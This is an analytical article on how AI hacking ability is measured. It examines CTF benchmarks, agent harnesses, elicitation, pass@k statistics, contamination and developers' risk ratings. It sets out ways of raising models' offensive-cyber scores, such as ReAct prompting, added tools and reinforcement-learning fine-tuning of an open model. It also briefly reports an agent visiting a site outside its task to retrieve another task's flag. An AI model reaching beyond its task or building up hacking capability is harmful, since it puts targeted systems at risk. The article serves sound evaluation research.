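# Have language models passed the high-school level in hacking? Test scores, underelicitation and cyber-risk assessment

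## Hacking competitions, AI agents and elicitation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer commands, so they can try to break into computers. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers measure how well models do this, often with puzzles from hacking competitions. In December 2024 the research group Palisade Research reported that a simple program built on OpenAI's models had solved 95% of a set of puzzles from a competition for students. Earlier studies had reported scores between 29% and 72%. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models had passed the high-school level in hacking and that their hacking ability was "underelicited", meaning that the tests had failed to bring it out.

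As of December 2026, language models have passed the high-school level in hacking by a wide margin. With their safeguards off, two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The claim about underelicitation is harder to assess. If a change in the test setup can raise a model's score by tens of points, it is unclear how to interpret a low score.

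### Capture-the-flag challenges and picoCTF

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a security puzzle. Its author hides a short string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system or file, and anyone who submits the right string gets the points. An easy challenge might be a text file containing only `synt{uryyb}`. The solver has to notice that each letter has been shifted thirteen places in the alphabet, then shift them back to get `flag{hello}`. Checking an answer takes a simple string comparison and no human judgment, so CTFs are convenient for testing software repeatedly.

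Palisade's puzzles fell into six typical categories. General skills covers the command line, file formats and simple encodings like the one above. Forensics means recovering data from sources such as images, disk copies or recordings of network traffic. In cryptography, the solver gets an encrypted flag or faces a remote system that guards the flag with encryption. Reverse engineering means taking a finished program apart to find the weakness that leads to the flag. In web exploitation, the flag is on a machine that runs vulnerable software, and the solver has to get in over the network. Binary exploitation, which competitors call "pwn", means finding an input that makes a running program do something its author never intended. OpenAI describes the last four similarly in the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for its o3 and o4-mini models.

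The puzzles came from picoCTF, a competition that Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab institute has run since 2013. About 6,600 students and teachers took part in the first year, according to the university's *CMU’s picoCTF Seeks To Make Cybersecurity Education More Accessible*, which calls it the largest high school hacking competition in the world. For years the platform mostly closed between annual events. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports from CyLab's own records that the platform has stayed open all year for practice since late 2020 and now has more than a million registered users and 561 problems.

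The name "high school competition" is a little misleading, because picoCTF also invites middle school and college students and lets anyone aged 13 or over play, alone or in a team of up to five. American middle and high school students have their own scoreboard, with a top prize of $2,000, and there is a bracket for "all other players". About 30% of the people who took part in March 2026 were in middle or high school (4,338 of 14,286). Anthropic, which entered its model Claude in 2025, reports that 6,533 of the 10,460 teams on the scoreboard that year solved at least one challenge. A model's percentile rank therefore depends a good deal on whether the roughly 3,900 teams that solved nothing are counted.

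### How an agent works through a challenge

A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt a CTF, it needs software that passes it the instructions, runs the commands it writes and enforces the limits. This software is called a harness, or a scaffold in some sources. A model that issues commands and reads the results until it finishes or runs out of budget is called an agent.

In the challenge with the shifted letters, the harness first sends the model the task description. The model replies with a command to list the files in the folder. The harness runs the command on an isolated machine and returns the output, called an "observation", which shows one file. The model's second command prints the file, which contains `synt{uryyb}`. Its third shifts the letters back to give `flag{hello}`, which the model submits in its fourth turn. Harder challenges follow the same loop with more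 turns.

How much the model can do and see depends on the harness. In the baseline that Turtayev and colleagues started from, the agent had ten commands per task. It could see at most five earlier commands and their outputs, with each output cut to 500 characters. Ten turns proved too few, because agents often found the flag but had no turn left to submit it. Such a run counts as a failure, just like one in which the model understood nothing. For comparison, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes tests with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt.

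### Elicitation and its levers

Elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls it "part science, part craft", and cites research in which it improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. By those figures, a tester who skips elicitation may in effect be grading a much weaker model. The main things a tester can change are, roughly from least to most resource-intensive, the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the token budget and further training.

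Changing the prompt takes almost no effort. Turtayev and colleagues gained the most from ReAct, a known technique in which the model writes out a thought before each command. They also had the model write a plan partway through the task.

Giving a model tools takes some engineering time. Palisade's researchers installed the packages that their model kept trying to use, and ran everything on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with common security software. Anthropic saw how much tools matter during picoCTF 2025, when Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher typed challenges into the ordinary chat window by hand, and far faster once it had Kali Linux to work in. This was not a controlled experiment, since the two methods were used at different stages of the competition and on different puzzles, but both used the same model within about a week.

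The cost of testing a model on a task rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so Palisade left o1-preview, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, out of its repeated-attempt tests.

The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt before the harness stops it. Raising it gets expensive because the model has to process a longer history at each turn. A larger budget also helps only models that can use it. OpenAI says o3 and o4-mini got better CTF results than their predecessors partly because they can make use of long runs.

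Further training is the most expensive elicitation method, and the only one that changes the model itself. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used it on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. To find out the worst that someone could do with the model after release, they tried to make it as capable at hacking as possible by training it on CTF challenges with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. The trained model still fell short of o3. Elicitation can close a large gap between a model's score and its ability, but the gap between two models may be larger.

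No tester uses every elicitation method to its limit. OpenAI therefore presents its results as a lower bound, and says that more prompting, more fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolding could reveal more capability. How far a tester should go depends partly on which users the test is meant to represent. AISI points out that malicious users differ in skill and computing power. Few could run a training programme like the one for gpt-oss.

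### Counting attempts: pass@k

Because repeated attempts raise scores so easily, results need a label that gives their number. The usual one is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

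pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, the chance of five failures is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. A model that solves a task 30% of the time in one attempt will therefore solve it at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time.

In practice nobody knows p. The tester runs the task n times, counts c successes, and has to work from those. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most researchers now use:

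pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that all failed. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the record contain no success. With ten attempts, three successes and k = 5, the fraction is 21/252, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

Putting the observed 30% straight into the first formula, which gives 83%, is a biased method because three out of ten is a noisy estimate of p and the noise does not cancel out. If the true rate is exactly 30% and a tester repeats the ten-attempt experiment many times, this shortcut averages about 76%, while the estimator averages the correct 83%. Chen and colleagues call the shortcut's error a consistent underestimate.

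According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator requires independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. Palisade met the first condition by wiping both the agent's memory and the machine between attempts. The second is easier to neglect. OpenAI ran o3 sixteen times on each challenge and reported pass@12. With these numbers, the estimator gives a challenge 75% credit for one success in sixteen, so a single lucky run changes the result considerably.

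Applying the first formula to a whole benchmark overestimates the gain from repeated attempts. In Palisade's baseline, GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 tasks (47%) in one attempt. If it had had a 47% chance on every task, it would have solved practically all of them in ten attempts, but it solved 53. The model succeeds nearly every time on some tasks and almost never on others, so repetition mostly helps with the ones in between. Repeated attempts therefore separate tasks that a model does unreliably from tasks that it can't do at all in that harness.

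An attacker who can easily retry and immediately see whether an attempt worked will succeed at roughly the pass@10 rate, but pass@1 is the more accurate estimate when one failed attempt sets off an alarm.

### Three meanings of "high-school level"

"High-school level" can mean that a task was written for high-school students, that an expert thinks it requires high-school skills, or that real high-school students can solve it. People switch between these meanings, although a task can meet one and not the others.

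Palisade bases its claim on picoCTF's intended audience. Turtayev and colleagues describe picoCTF as a practice platform "of high-school level", but they give no students' scores on the same tasks. The intended audience is a loose measure of difficulty because picoCTF's puzzles range from beginner to expert. Some are not much harder than the shifted letters above, while Solfire, from 2022, requires expert knowledge of blockchain security, according to Kearns and colleagues.

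OpenAI has relied on the judgement of a cybersecurity specialist on its staff, who sorted more than a hundred public challenges by whether they needed high-school, collegiate or professional knowledge. But OpenAI has changed its rules for choosing the high-school challenges while keeping the label. In the o3 and o4-mini card, it required most of them to involve two or more chained steps, with no solution that could be copied from a textbook. It had waived that requirement for the high-school set in the earlier o1 card.

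Students' own results seem the obvious measure of the high-school level in hacking, and by that measure the level was never very high. In the years before 2026, picoCTF entrants, including adults, solved only 5–7% of the hard challenges. Among active first-time entrants in 2021, 2023 and 2024, 20–26% solved at least one hard challenge. About one in five American school teams did so in 2025.

In 2026 half of them did. The median time before someone first solved a hard challenge fell to 5 minutes, from between 40 and 340 minutes in the previous five years. Kearns and colleagues considered whether the puzzles had become easier, answers had leaked, or stronger people had entered, and found that none of these explanations fitted the record well. They think AI help is the most plausible cause, though the platform can't detect what software entrants use on their own computers. If they are right,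 comparing a model with the students of 2026 partly means comparing it with other models, and results from before 2023 are a safer guide to what teenagers can do unaided.

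## The 95% score on a high-school hacking benchmark

Palisade's agent scored 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 picoCTF puzzles that researchers from Princeton University and the University of Chicago compiled in 2023. Other teams had already tested models on these puzzles, and most concluded that the models were weak hackers. Palisade claims that those earlier tests underelicited the models, so how the tests were run matters as much as the design of Palisade's agent.

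### A hundred puzzles from picoCTF

InterCode-CTF grew out of a more general testing tool. In *InterCode*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) objected that most coding tests asked a model for a finished answer in one attempt, whereas programmers run their code, look at the result and correct it. Their software let models work the same way inside Docker containers, isolated environments that a tester can reset after each task. The first tasks involved databases, Python and the command line, and they suggested hacking puzzles as one extension.

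They soon built that extension themselves. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues describe in *Language Agents as Hackers* (2023) how two of them, who had some CTF experience, went through puzzles on the picoCTF website. When they solved one, they copied its files into a container and solved it again there to make sure an agent could do it too. They got through 100 puzzles in six hours, spending 3.5 minutes on each on average and up to 15 on the difficult ones.

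This procedure made the benchmark easier than picoCTF as a whole, because a puzzle was included only if two researchers with "rudimentary" security skills could solve it. The containers also had no web browser, which ruled out many web puzzles. The final set had 33 puzzles in general skills, 27 in reverse engineering, 19 in cryptography, 15 in forensics, 4 in binary exploitation and 2 in web exploitation.

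GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved 40 of the 100 tasks with ten turns per task. Half of its successes were in general skills. It solved 7 of the 27 reverse engineering tasks, 4 of the 19 in cryptography and none of the 4 in binary exploitation. It found every flag it got within about four turns. If its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes. GPT-3.5 and two open models did worse because they could not reliably write commands that the harness could read. Yang and colleagues concluded that language models had rudimentary knowledge of cybersecurity but could not carry out multi-step tasks "out-of-the-box".

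The "out-of-the-box" qualification is important because the prompt restricted GPT-4 to commands and explicitly ruled out explanations, so the model couldn't reason in writing before it acted. One of the failed runs printed in the paper also raises doubts about the harness. The task involved a short program that requires a password, which is visible in its source code. GPT-4 read the source on its second turn, and on its third it wrote a command that should have passed the password to the program. The output contained only the password and not the text the program normally prints to request it, so the harness may have run only the first half of the command. GPT-4 then submitted the password as if it were the flag and spent its remaining turns repeating the same steps. Yang and colleagues attributed the failure to the model.

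A small error also favours GPT-4. One of the three worked examples in the prompt gives the complete solution, including the flag, to a task that the same paper lists as a GPT-4 success.

### Gemini and EnIGMA

Google DeepMind used the benchmark to look for dangerous capabilities in its Gemini 1.0 models. According to Turtayev and colleagues, Phuong and colleagues (2024) reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks and suggested that its ability to exploit systems was low. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), reports similar results from the company's hacking tests. The strongest Gemini models could solve "various entry-level, tactical challenges", but every model struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning.

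The figure of 81 tasks is hard to reconcile with other counts. Turtayev and colleagues list 15 tasks that both teams left out and 7 that only DeepMind did, which would leave 78. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), Google's report on its open model of that name, gives a third count and reports that Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved 28 of 76 tasks, or 37%. The low end of the range that Palisade set out to beat could therefore be 29% or 37%, depending on which Google document one uses.

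A more important result in the same table of the Gemma 2 report is that Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's next model, solved 62 of the 76 tasks, or 82%. The report came out in the summer of 2024, some months before Palisade's paper, but Turtayev and colleagues don't include the 82% in their table of earlier results. Riviere and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with other people's because they left out challenges that needed internet access. Palisade also left out tasks that relied on internet resources, though, so the two task sets are more alike than Riviere and colleagues suggest. Palisade Research says in a summary on its website that the benchmark "was previously considered hard for LLMs". That was a fair description in early 2024, but by August Gemini 1.5 Pro had already solved four-fifths of the tasks in Google's version.

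The other score that Palisade set out to beat was 72 of 100, from EnIGMA, a system that Abramovich and colleagues described in September 2024. EnIGMA gave models special tools for operating interactive programs, which keep running and wait for more input. According to Turtayev and colleagues, the EnIGMA team credited the high score to this novel harness. That claim was about engineering, but it also has an implication for risk, because fewer people can get a good score if it takes a sophisticated harness.

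### Palisade's agent, step by step

Turtayev and colleagues wanted to see how far they could get with simple methods. Google's Project Naptime had already raised models' scores on a different security benchmark by redesigning the agent. Turtayev's team started from the harness published by Yang and colleagues, which limited the agent to ten turns and a short memory, and read the logs to see where their agents went wrong.

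At first, with one attempt per task, GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 tasks and o1-preview solved 49, but GPT-4o solved only 26, even though it was newer than GPT-4. It seems unlikely that OpenAI had made its model that much worse at beginners' puzzles. A mismatch between GPT-4o and the harness is a more likely explanation, and what happened later supports it.

The researchers then made several fixes to the agent's setup. They gave it the full history of its commands and outputs instead of the last five. About one output in ten was too long for the model to take in, so they cut each one at 3,500 characters, seven times the old limit. They raised the number of turns from 10 to 12. They switched on "structured output", an OpenAI feature that makes the model reply in a fixed format, so that the harness can always find the command or the flag. They expanded the general tools with a program that CTF players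 often use on cryptography puzzles. They also banned interactive programs such as text editors, which was the opposite of EnIGMA's approach.

After the repairs, they compared ways of prompting the model. In Plan&Solve, the harness lists the files in the task's folder, and the model first writes a plan, then carries it out one command at a time. Before the sixth turn, it writes a new plan using what it has learned. This agent solved 56 tasks.

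ReAct, which has the model write a thought before every command, did better. Using GPT-4o and ten turns, it solved 71 tasks in a single attempt. Yang and colleagues had already tried both techniques on coding tasks in the original InterCode paper, but they had tested GPT-4 on the hacking puzzles with the prompt that forbade explanations.

ReAct&Plan combined the two. GPT-4o wrote the thoughts and commands for up to 30 turns, and before the twelfth turn the stronger o1-preview reviewed the work and wrote a plan. This version solved 76 tasks with one attempt at each and 81 with up to five. The 81 is the headline result, so the "plain" agent in the paper's title used two models and had up to five attempts at each task.

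Four tasks were still unsolved, so the researchers tried a more elaborate method called Tree of Thoughts. At each turn, the model proposes five different commands. The harness tries each one separately, resetting the container and replaying all the earlier commands every time. An evaluator then picks the two most promising results, and the agent continues from those. Despite the extra computation, this method solved 62 tasks, fewer than ReAct. Turtayev and colleagues think it added little because the tasks were straightforward. On a short puzzle, an agent that runs a bad command can usually just try another, so comparing five commands in advance doesn't help much.

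These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 85:

| Agent | Model | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-4o | 26 | 43 (ten attempts) |
| Baseline | GPT-4 | 40 | 53 (ten attempts) |
| Baseline | o1-preview | 49 | – |
| Plan&Solve | not specified | 56 | – |
| Tree of Thoughts | not specified | 62 | – |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 71 | 76 (five attempts) |
| ReAct&Plan | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for the plan | 76 | 81 (five attempts) |

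Palisade has described the effort behind these numbers in two ways. In the paper, Turtayev and colleagues write that "model capabilities may be unlocked with little engineering". On its website, Palisade Research says that eliciting the capabilities took "significant effort", and a graph in the paper shows the score rising over weeks of work. Both descriptions can be true, because anyone with basic programming skills could copy the finished agent, but a small team needed weeks of trial and error to develop it. An evaluator with two days to test a new model is in the same position as that team was at the start.

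### Which parts mattered

The researchers ran an ablation study to find out what each component contributed, changing one thing at a time in the best agent and rerunning it. Each run allowed five attempts per task.

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved (of 85) | Share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 95% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and commands | 71 | 84% | −10 |
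| InterCode's command parsing instead of structured output | 73 | 86% | −8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 91% | −4 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 92% | −3 |
| No added software packages | 78 | 92% | −3 |
| No plan, only ReAct | 78 | 92% | −3 |
| Plan by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 | 93% | −2 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. Turtayev and colleagues noticed early on that an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next with identical settings, but they report only one result for each change. If a change makes no real difference, any task whose result differs between the two runs is as likely to have moved one way as the other, like a coin toss. Losing three tasks and gaining none is then like three tosses landing the same way, which happens one time in four. For four tasks it is one time in eight. Only the two biggest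 drops, of eight and ten tasks, are hard to explain by chance, with probabilities of one in 128 and one in 512. This calculation is the most favourable to the paper, because it assumes that the changed agent didn't solve anything new.

So the study gives good evidence that two components affect the score, the model and the output format. The effect of the format somewhat weakens the case for reading these scores as measures of hacking ability. Writing a command in the layout that a particular harness expects has nothing to do with security, yet it made a difference of about eight tasks even for an agent with every other advantage.

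Removing one component at a time can also make each seem less important than it was. An agent without the added packages may install what it needs or write its own script if it still has 30 turns and five attempts. The study never removed ReAct, which the researchers call their most significant improvement, and never removed several components together, so its results can't explain how the score rose from the baseline to 81.

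### How much came from the model

The gap between the 29% and 95% scores in Palisade's abstract comes from changes in both the models and the harness. The 29% is Gemini 1.0's score, and the 95% is GPT-4o's with help from o1-preview.

GPT-4o is the best model for separating them because it was tested in both the old harness and the new one. In the old harness, it solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. In the new harness, where GPT-4o also wrote the plans, it solved 79 in five attempts. The extra attempts explain only a small part of this increase. If GPT-4o had a 30% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 97% of them in ten attempts, but in the old harness it failed 42 tasks ten times in a row. The new harness enabled it to solve at least 36 of those 42 in half as many attempts.

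In a single attempt at each task, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks (31%) with the baseline and 71 (84%) with ReAct, with ten turns per task in each case. The switch to ReAct combined longer memory, added tools, a fixed output format and written thoughts, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes raised the score. But because the model was the same, the increase is strong evidence of underelicitation in the old harness.

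The effect was large enough to reverse the ranking of models. An agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, to write its thoughts and commands solved 71 tasks in five attempts, while the much stronger o1-preview solved 49 in one attempt in the baseline harness. The number of attempts differed and o1-preview helped the small model with planning, so the two scores don't show which model is stronger.

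Google's results suggest that the better model raised the score. On the same 76 tasks, Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved 28 and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62. Riviere and colleagues refer readers to the DeepMind paper for their methods and mention no redesign of the agent harness. If the harness was about the same, the better model raised the score by about 45 percentage points without better elicitation.

This weakens Palisade Research's conclusion that the benchmark had seemed hard "due to the lack of effective elicitation strategies". The evidence for that is good for GPT-4o, but Palisade never ran Gemini 1.0 in its own harness, and it ran GPT-4 only in the baseline, where the model reached 53 with ten attempts. Gemini 1.0 might have solved 80% of the tasks with ReAct and better tools. It may also have been a much weaker hacker than GPT-4o, in which case DeepMind was roughly right about the model it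 tested. Turtayev and colleagues also say that their result contradicts the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), in which OpenAI reports that GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school-level tasks in ten attempts. OpenAI tested the same model, but on its own collection of tasks.

### Recounting 81 out of 85

Palisade removed 15 of the original 100 tasks, leaving 85. Twelve of the removed tasks needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required the agent to look at an image, and one had a flag that no longer matched the website it came from. Removing tasks that nobody can solve is reasonable because they don't measure a model's ability, but removing the two image tasks is more debatable because a person could solve them. Palisade's agent solved 81 of the full set of 100.

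The choice of denominator matters most for the comparison with EnIGMA, which Palisade gives as 95% against 72%. EnIGMA solved 72 of all 100 tasks. If the 15 tasks were already unsolvable for EnIGMA, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85%, and the gap shrinks from 23 points to 11. Palisade's agent was still ahead, and it was also simpler.

Removing the 15 tasks also cut the binary exploitation category from four tasks to one. Palisade Research reports that its agent solves 100% of the binary exploitation and web exploitation categories, which contain one task and two tasks respectively. Those three tasks most resemble breaking into a running system. The other 82 involve decoding, decrypting, searching files and taking programs apart. A real attacker needs these skills too, but a near-perfect score on them is weak evidence that an agent can break into systems.

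Some of the paper's percentages are wrong, so the counts are more reliable. For forensics, the paper reports 10 of 12 as 91%, but the correct figure is 83%. The count is probably correct, because the six categories add up to 81 only if forensics contributes 10. Most of the other errors come from rounding down, and none affects the 95%.

With 85 tasks, chance also affects the score. If the tasks were a random sample from a large pool of similar puzzles, solving 81 of them would give a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 98% for the true success rate. Even the bottom of that range is well above EnIGMA's 72%.

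Palisade developed its agent on the same tasks it used for the final score, which is a more serious problem that the interval doesn't cover. The researchers read the logs, saw which programs the model tried to use, installed them, moved the planning step around, and kept what worked. Then they reported the best of several designs. A common precaution is to set some tasks aside at the beginning, develop the agent on the rest, and use the reserved tasks once at the end. Without this precaution, some of the 81 solved tasks may reflect design choices that happened to suit these tasks.

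Tuning is a legitimate part of elicitation, so it doesn't undermine the evidence that GPT-4o could solve these tasks. But as a prediction of how the agent would do on fresh picoCTF puzzles, 95% is probably somewhat too high. It is unlikely to be far too high, because most of the changes would help with almost any puzzle, and the agent solved only three fewer tasks without the added packages. Google's later results with a different harness are also reassuring. By July 2025, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) described InterCode-CTF as "largely saturated", with little difference between two generations of Gemini models. Google used a simple agent that could run commands and revise its plans, and counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded.

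### Could the models have known the answers?

picoCTF's puzzles are public, and so is InterCode-CTF, with its answers. OpenAI's models might have seen some of the flags in training, and an agent that remembers a flag doesn't need to hack anything. This is called contamination. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious of their own results, partly because their scores were so much higher than everyone else's with fairly similar agents, and partly because an agent built on the older GPT-3.5 sometimes got stuck and then submitted flags that belonged to other tasks.

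The researchers told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and gave it 12 turns per task. It got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which the researchers read as a sign that the tasks were straightforward.

Nine correct flags make little difference to the 95% score. Even if the agent had solved all nine tasks in the main experiment, excluding them would leave 72 of 76, which is still 95%. If some of the nine were among its four failures, the score would be slightly higher.

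However, the test is crude and can err in both directions. It may count a task as contaminated when the model has actually solved it. If a puzzle's description contains the whole problem, such as a line of shifted letters, a capable model can work out the answer by reasoning alone and submit it immediately.

The test can also miss puzzles that were in the model's training data, which is the more worrying error. Competitors publish explanations of how they solved old puzzles, and a model trained on one may have memorized the method but not the flag. It then fails when asked for the flag alone, but goes straight to the right tool when given the files and a command line. The model may also recall a solution only when shown a particular file name or piece of code, which the test never includes. The test therefore can't establish whether an agent that solves a puzzle in one or two turns worked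 it out quickly or remembered it from training.

A subtler kind of leak occurred in one run, when the agent visited a website whose address belonged to a different task in the benchmark and found that task's flag there. The address was not part of the task the agent had been given, so the model had presumably learned it in training. Turtayev and colleagues conclude that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, and they suggest that this may explain why GPT models had higher baseline scores than Gemini models. They still believe that the improvement from better elicitation is genuine.

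On that last point, they have a good argument that they don't make explicitly. GPT-4o had the same training data in every experiment, so it had memorised just as much when it solved 43 tasks in ten attempts with the old harness. Memory alone therefore can't account for the rise to 79. It could have contributed if the new harness gave the model more chances to use what it had memorised, for example by having the right program already installed. Contamination is thus a bigger threat to the claim about the high-school level than to the claim about underelicitation, because a model that has already seen the solutions can score 95% without being good at hacking.

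### What "high school level" meant in the paper

Turtayev and colleagues write that language models "have surpassed the high school level in offensive cybersecurity", but neither they nor the earlier teams had students' scores for comparison. Nobody knows what a typical picoCTF entrant would score on these 85 tasks with the same tools and five tries at each. Palisade compared AI with people only later, when it invited AI teams into live hacking contests, as described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025).

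The closest thing to a human baseline is the time that Yang and colleagues, who were computer science researchers, spent on the puzzles while building the benchmark. *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) gives a similar estimate of between 10 seconds and 10 minutes of human time for the InterCode-CTF tasks, which it calls beginner challenges. Those times were estimated with AI assistance rather than measured. The same paper gives a range of 2 minutes to 25 hours for Cybench, a benchmark drawn from international competitions. InterCode-CTF belongs near the easy end of what high-school competitors face. But even the teams ranked sixth to fiftieth in the world failed between 8% and 29% of picoCTF's hard challenges each year from 2021 to 2025, according to Kearns and colleagues.

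A benchmark of this kind also can't support the word "surpassed", because a model could get nearly everything right on an easy test whether it was slightly or enormously better than the test requires. Google's 2024 results suggest that a good score on InterCode-CTF implied little about harder work at the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 82% of Google's InterCode-CTF tasks, but only 4 of 13 challenges in the company's internal set and none of 13 in a set based on Hack The Box, a training platform for security professionals. Underelicitation may have lowered those scores too. Turtayev and colleagues recommend that future work move to harder puzzles.

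Palisade's paper supports the conclusion that by December 2024 an agent made from commercially available models, with a simple harness and five attempts per puzzle, could solve nearly all of InterCode-CTF, a set of short puzzles written for high-school students. The benchmark was therefore no longer a useful test of the best models. To show that those models outperformed high-school students, Palisade would have needed students' scores on the same puzzles, or new puzzles too hard for most of the students.

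## Developers' tests graded by school level

GPT-4o solved 84% of the InterCode-CTF puzzles in one attempt with Palisade's ReAct agent, but only 19% of OpenAI's own high-school tasks in ten attempts. OpenAI's tests mattered more because the company used them to decide how dangerous each new model was and what safeguards it needed.

### How OpenAI sorted the tasks

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 CTF tasks in Kali Linux, allowing up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It later allowed o1 up to 60. OpenAI based its high-school, collegiate and professional labels on its in-house specialist's judgement, not on students' results.

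OpenAI's rule requiring at least two chained steps always applied to collegiate and professional tasks, but it applied to most high-school tasks only in the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini. In the August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI stated the rule only for the two higher levels. The tasks may have changed less than the wording, since a task can have two steps even if no rule requires them. OpenAI's high-school level was probably stricter than picoCTF's, which includes one-step decoding puzzles.

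Experts also label a task with a particular solution in mind, and a model may find an easier one, so solving a "professional" task is not always evidence of professional skill. In September 2024, o1-preview did better on the professional tasks than on the collegiate ones. OpenAI explained that the professional set was much larger and more varied, and that most of the solutions were shortcuts the contest organizers had not foreseen. One challenge was meant to require an advanced programming technique, the only one shown in public solution guides, but a simple technique also worked.

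### From 19% to 89%

OpenAI published these scores by school level. The risk rating in the last column comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for assessing dangerous capabilities.

| Model | Card | Attempts | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o1-preview, near-final | September 2024 | 12 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% | Low |
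| o1-preview, final | September 2024 | 12 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% | Low |
| o1-preview, re-scored | December 2024 | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 12 | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 12 | 80% | 55% | 41% | Below High |
| o3 | April 2025 | 12 | 89% | 68% | 59% | Below High |

By this measure, OpenAI's models could solve most high-school tasks and more than half of the professional ones by April 2025, four months after Palisade's paper. OpenAI credited the jump partly to better use of tools.

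GPT-4o's 19% is probably low partly because the tasks were hard. Even in InterCode's original ten-turn harness, GPT-4o solved 51% of Palisade's 85 puzzles with ten attempts at each. OpenAI gave it three times as many turns and a machine with many security tools, so OpenAI's harness alone is unlikely to explain the lower score.

But some of the failures look avoidable. OpenAI noted that GPT-4o sometimes printed large files that filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Palisade had prevented this by shortening long outputs. Running Palisade's agent on OpenAI's tasks would show how much such fixes raise scores, but outsiders can't do this because OpenAI's system cards don't identify the tasks.

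### Why o1-preview's score nearly doubled

In September 2024, OpenAI reported a headline score of 26.7% for o1-preview on high-school tasks. In December, in the system card for o1, it reported 50% for o1-preview. OpenAI wrote that the new results "differ slightly" from the earlier ones because of "updated evaluation methodology", and did not elaborate.

Most of the increase on high-school tasks came from testing a newer version of the model. A near-final checkpoint, a copy saved before training was complete, scored 26.7%. OpenAI reported in the same September card that the final version scored 43.0%. The change from the checkpoint to the final version therefore accounts for about 16 of the 23 points, and whatever OpenAI changed between September and December accounts for the other seven.

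The collegiate scores need a different explanation, because both versions of o1-preview scored 0% in September. The whole rise to 25% came after OpenAI had tested the final model, and it was too large to be described as "slightly".

Safety training probably didn't cause the later rise. OpenAI distinguishes "pre-mitigation" models from "post-mitigation" ones, which have extra training to refuse harmful requests. In September, the final post-mitigation version of o1-preview scored about the same as the pre-mitigation one, so refusals weren't lowering its score much by then, though they may have lowered the near-final version's score.

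Repairs to the tasks are a more plausible cause. In January 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it had updated a few challenges over time, less than 10% of the set, to fix startup problems and other bugs. A challenge that doesn't start usually counts as a failure. Because the collegiate set was much smaller than the professional one, a few repairs could have raised the collegiate score considerably. A better prompt or harness could also have raised it, and OpenAI's explanation is too brief to distinguish these causes.

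In the December card, the newer o1 did no better than o1-preview at any level, and OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. A skill unrelated to security affected the hacking score, as the output format did in Palisade's ablation study.

OpenAI had also tested a near-final version of o1. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card was largely not about the model OpenAI had released. o1-preview had gained 16 points on the high-school tasks between its near-final and final versions. If o1 improved by a similar amount, the published score of 46% would have been too low for the released model.

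METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found further signs of underelicitation in o1. It judged about 70% of the failures it observed on its own varied agent tasks to be likely spurious, including failures to use the provided tools correctly. The percentage doesn't apply to OpenAI's scores because METR's tasks were not CTFs, but CTF agents also depend on using tools correctly.

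### Low, Medium and High

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini Low for cybersecurity because it judged that they did not sufficiently advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities.

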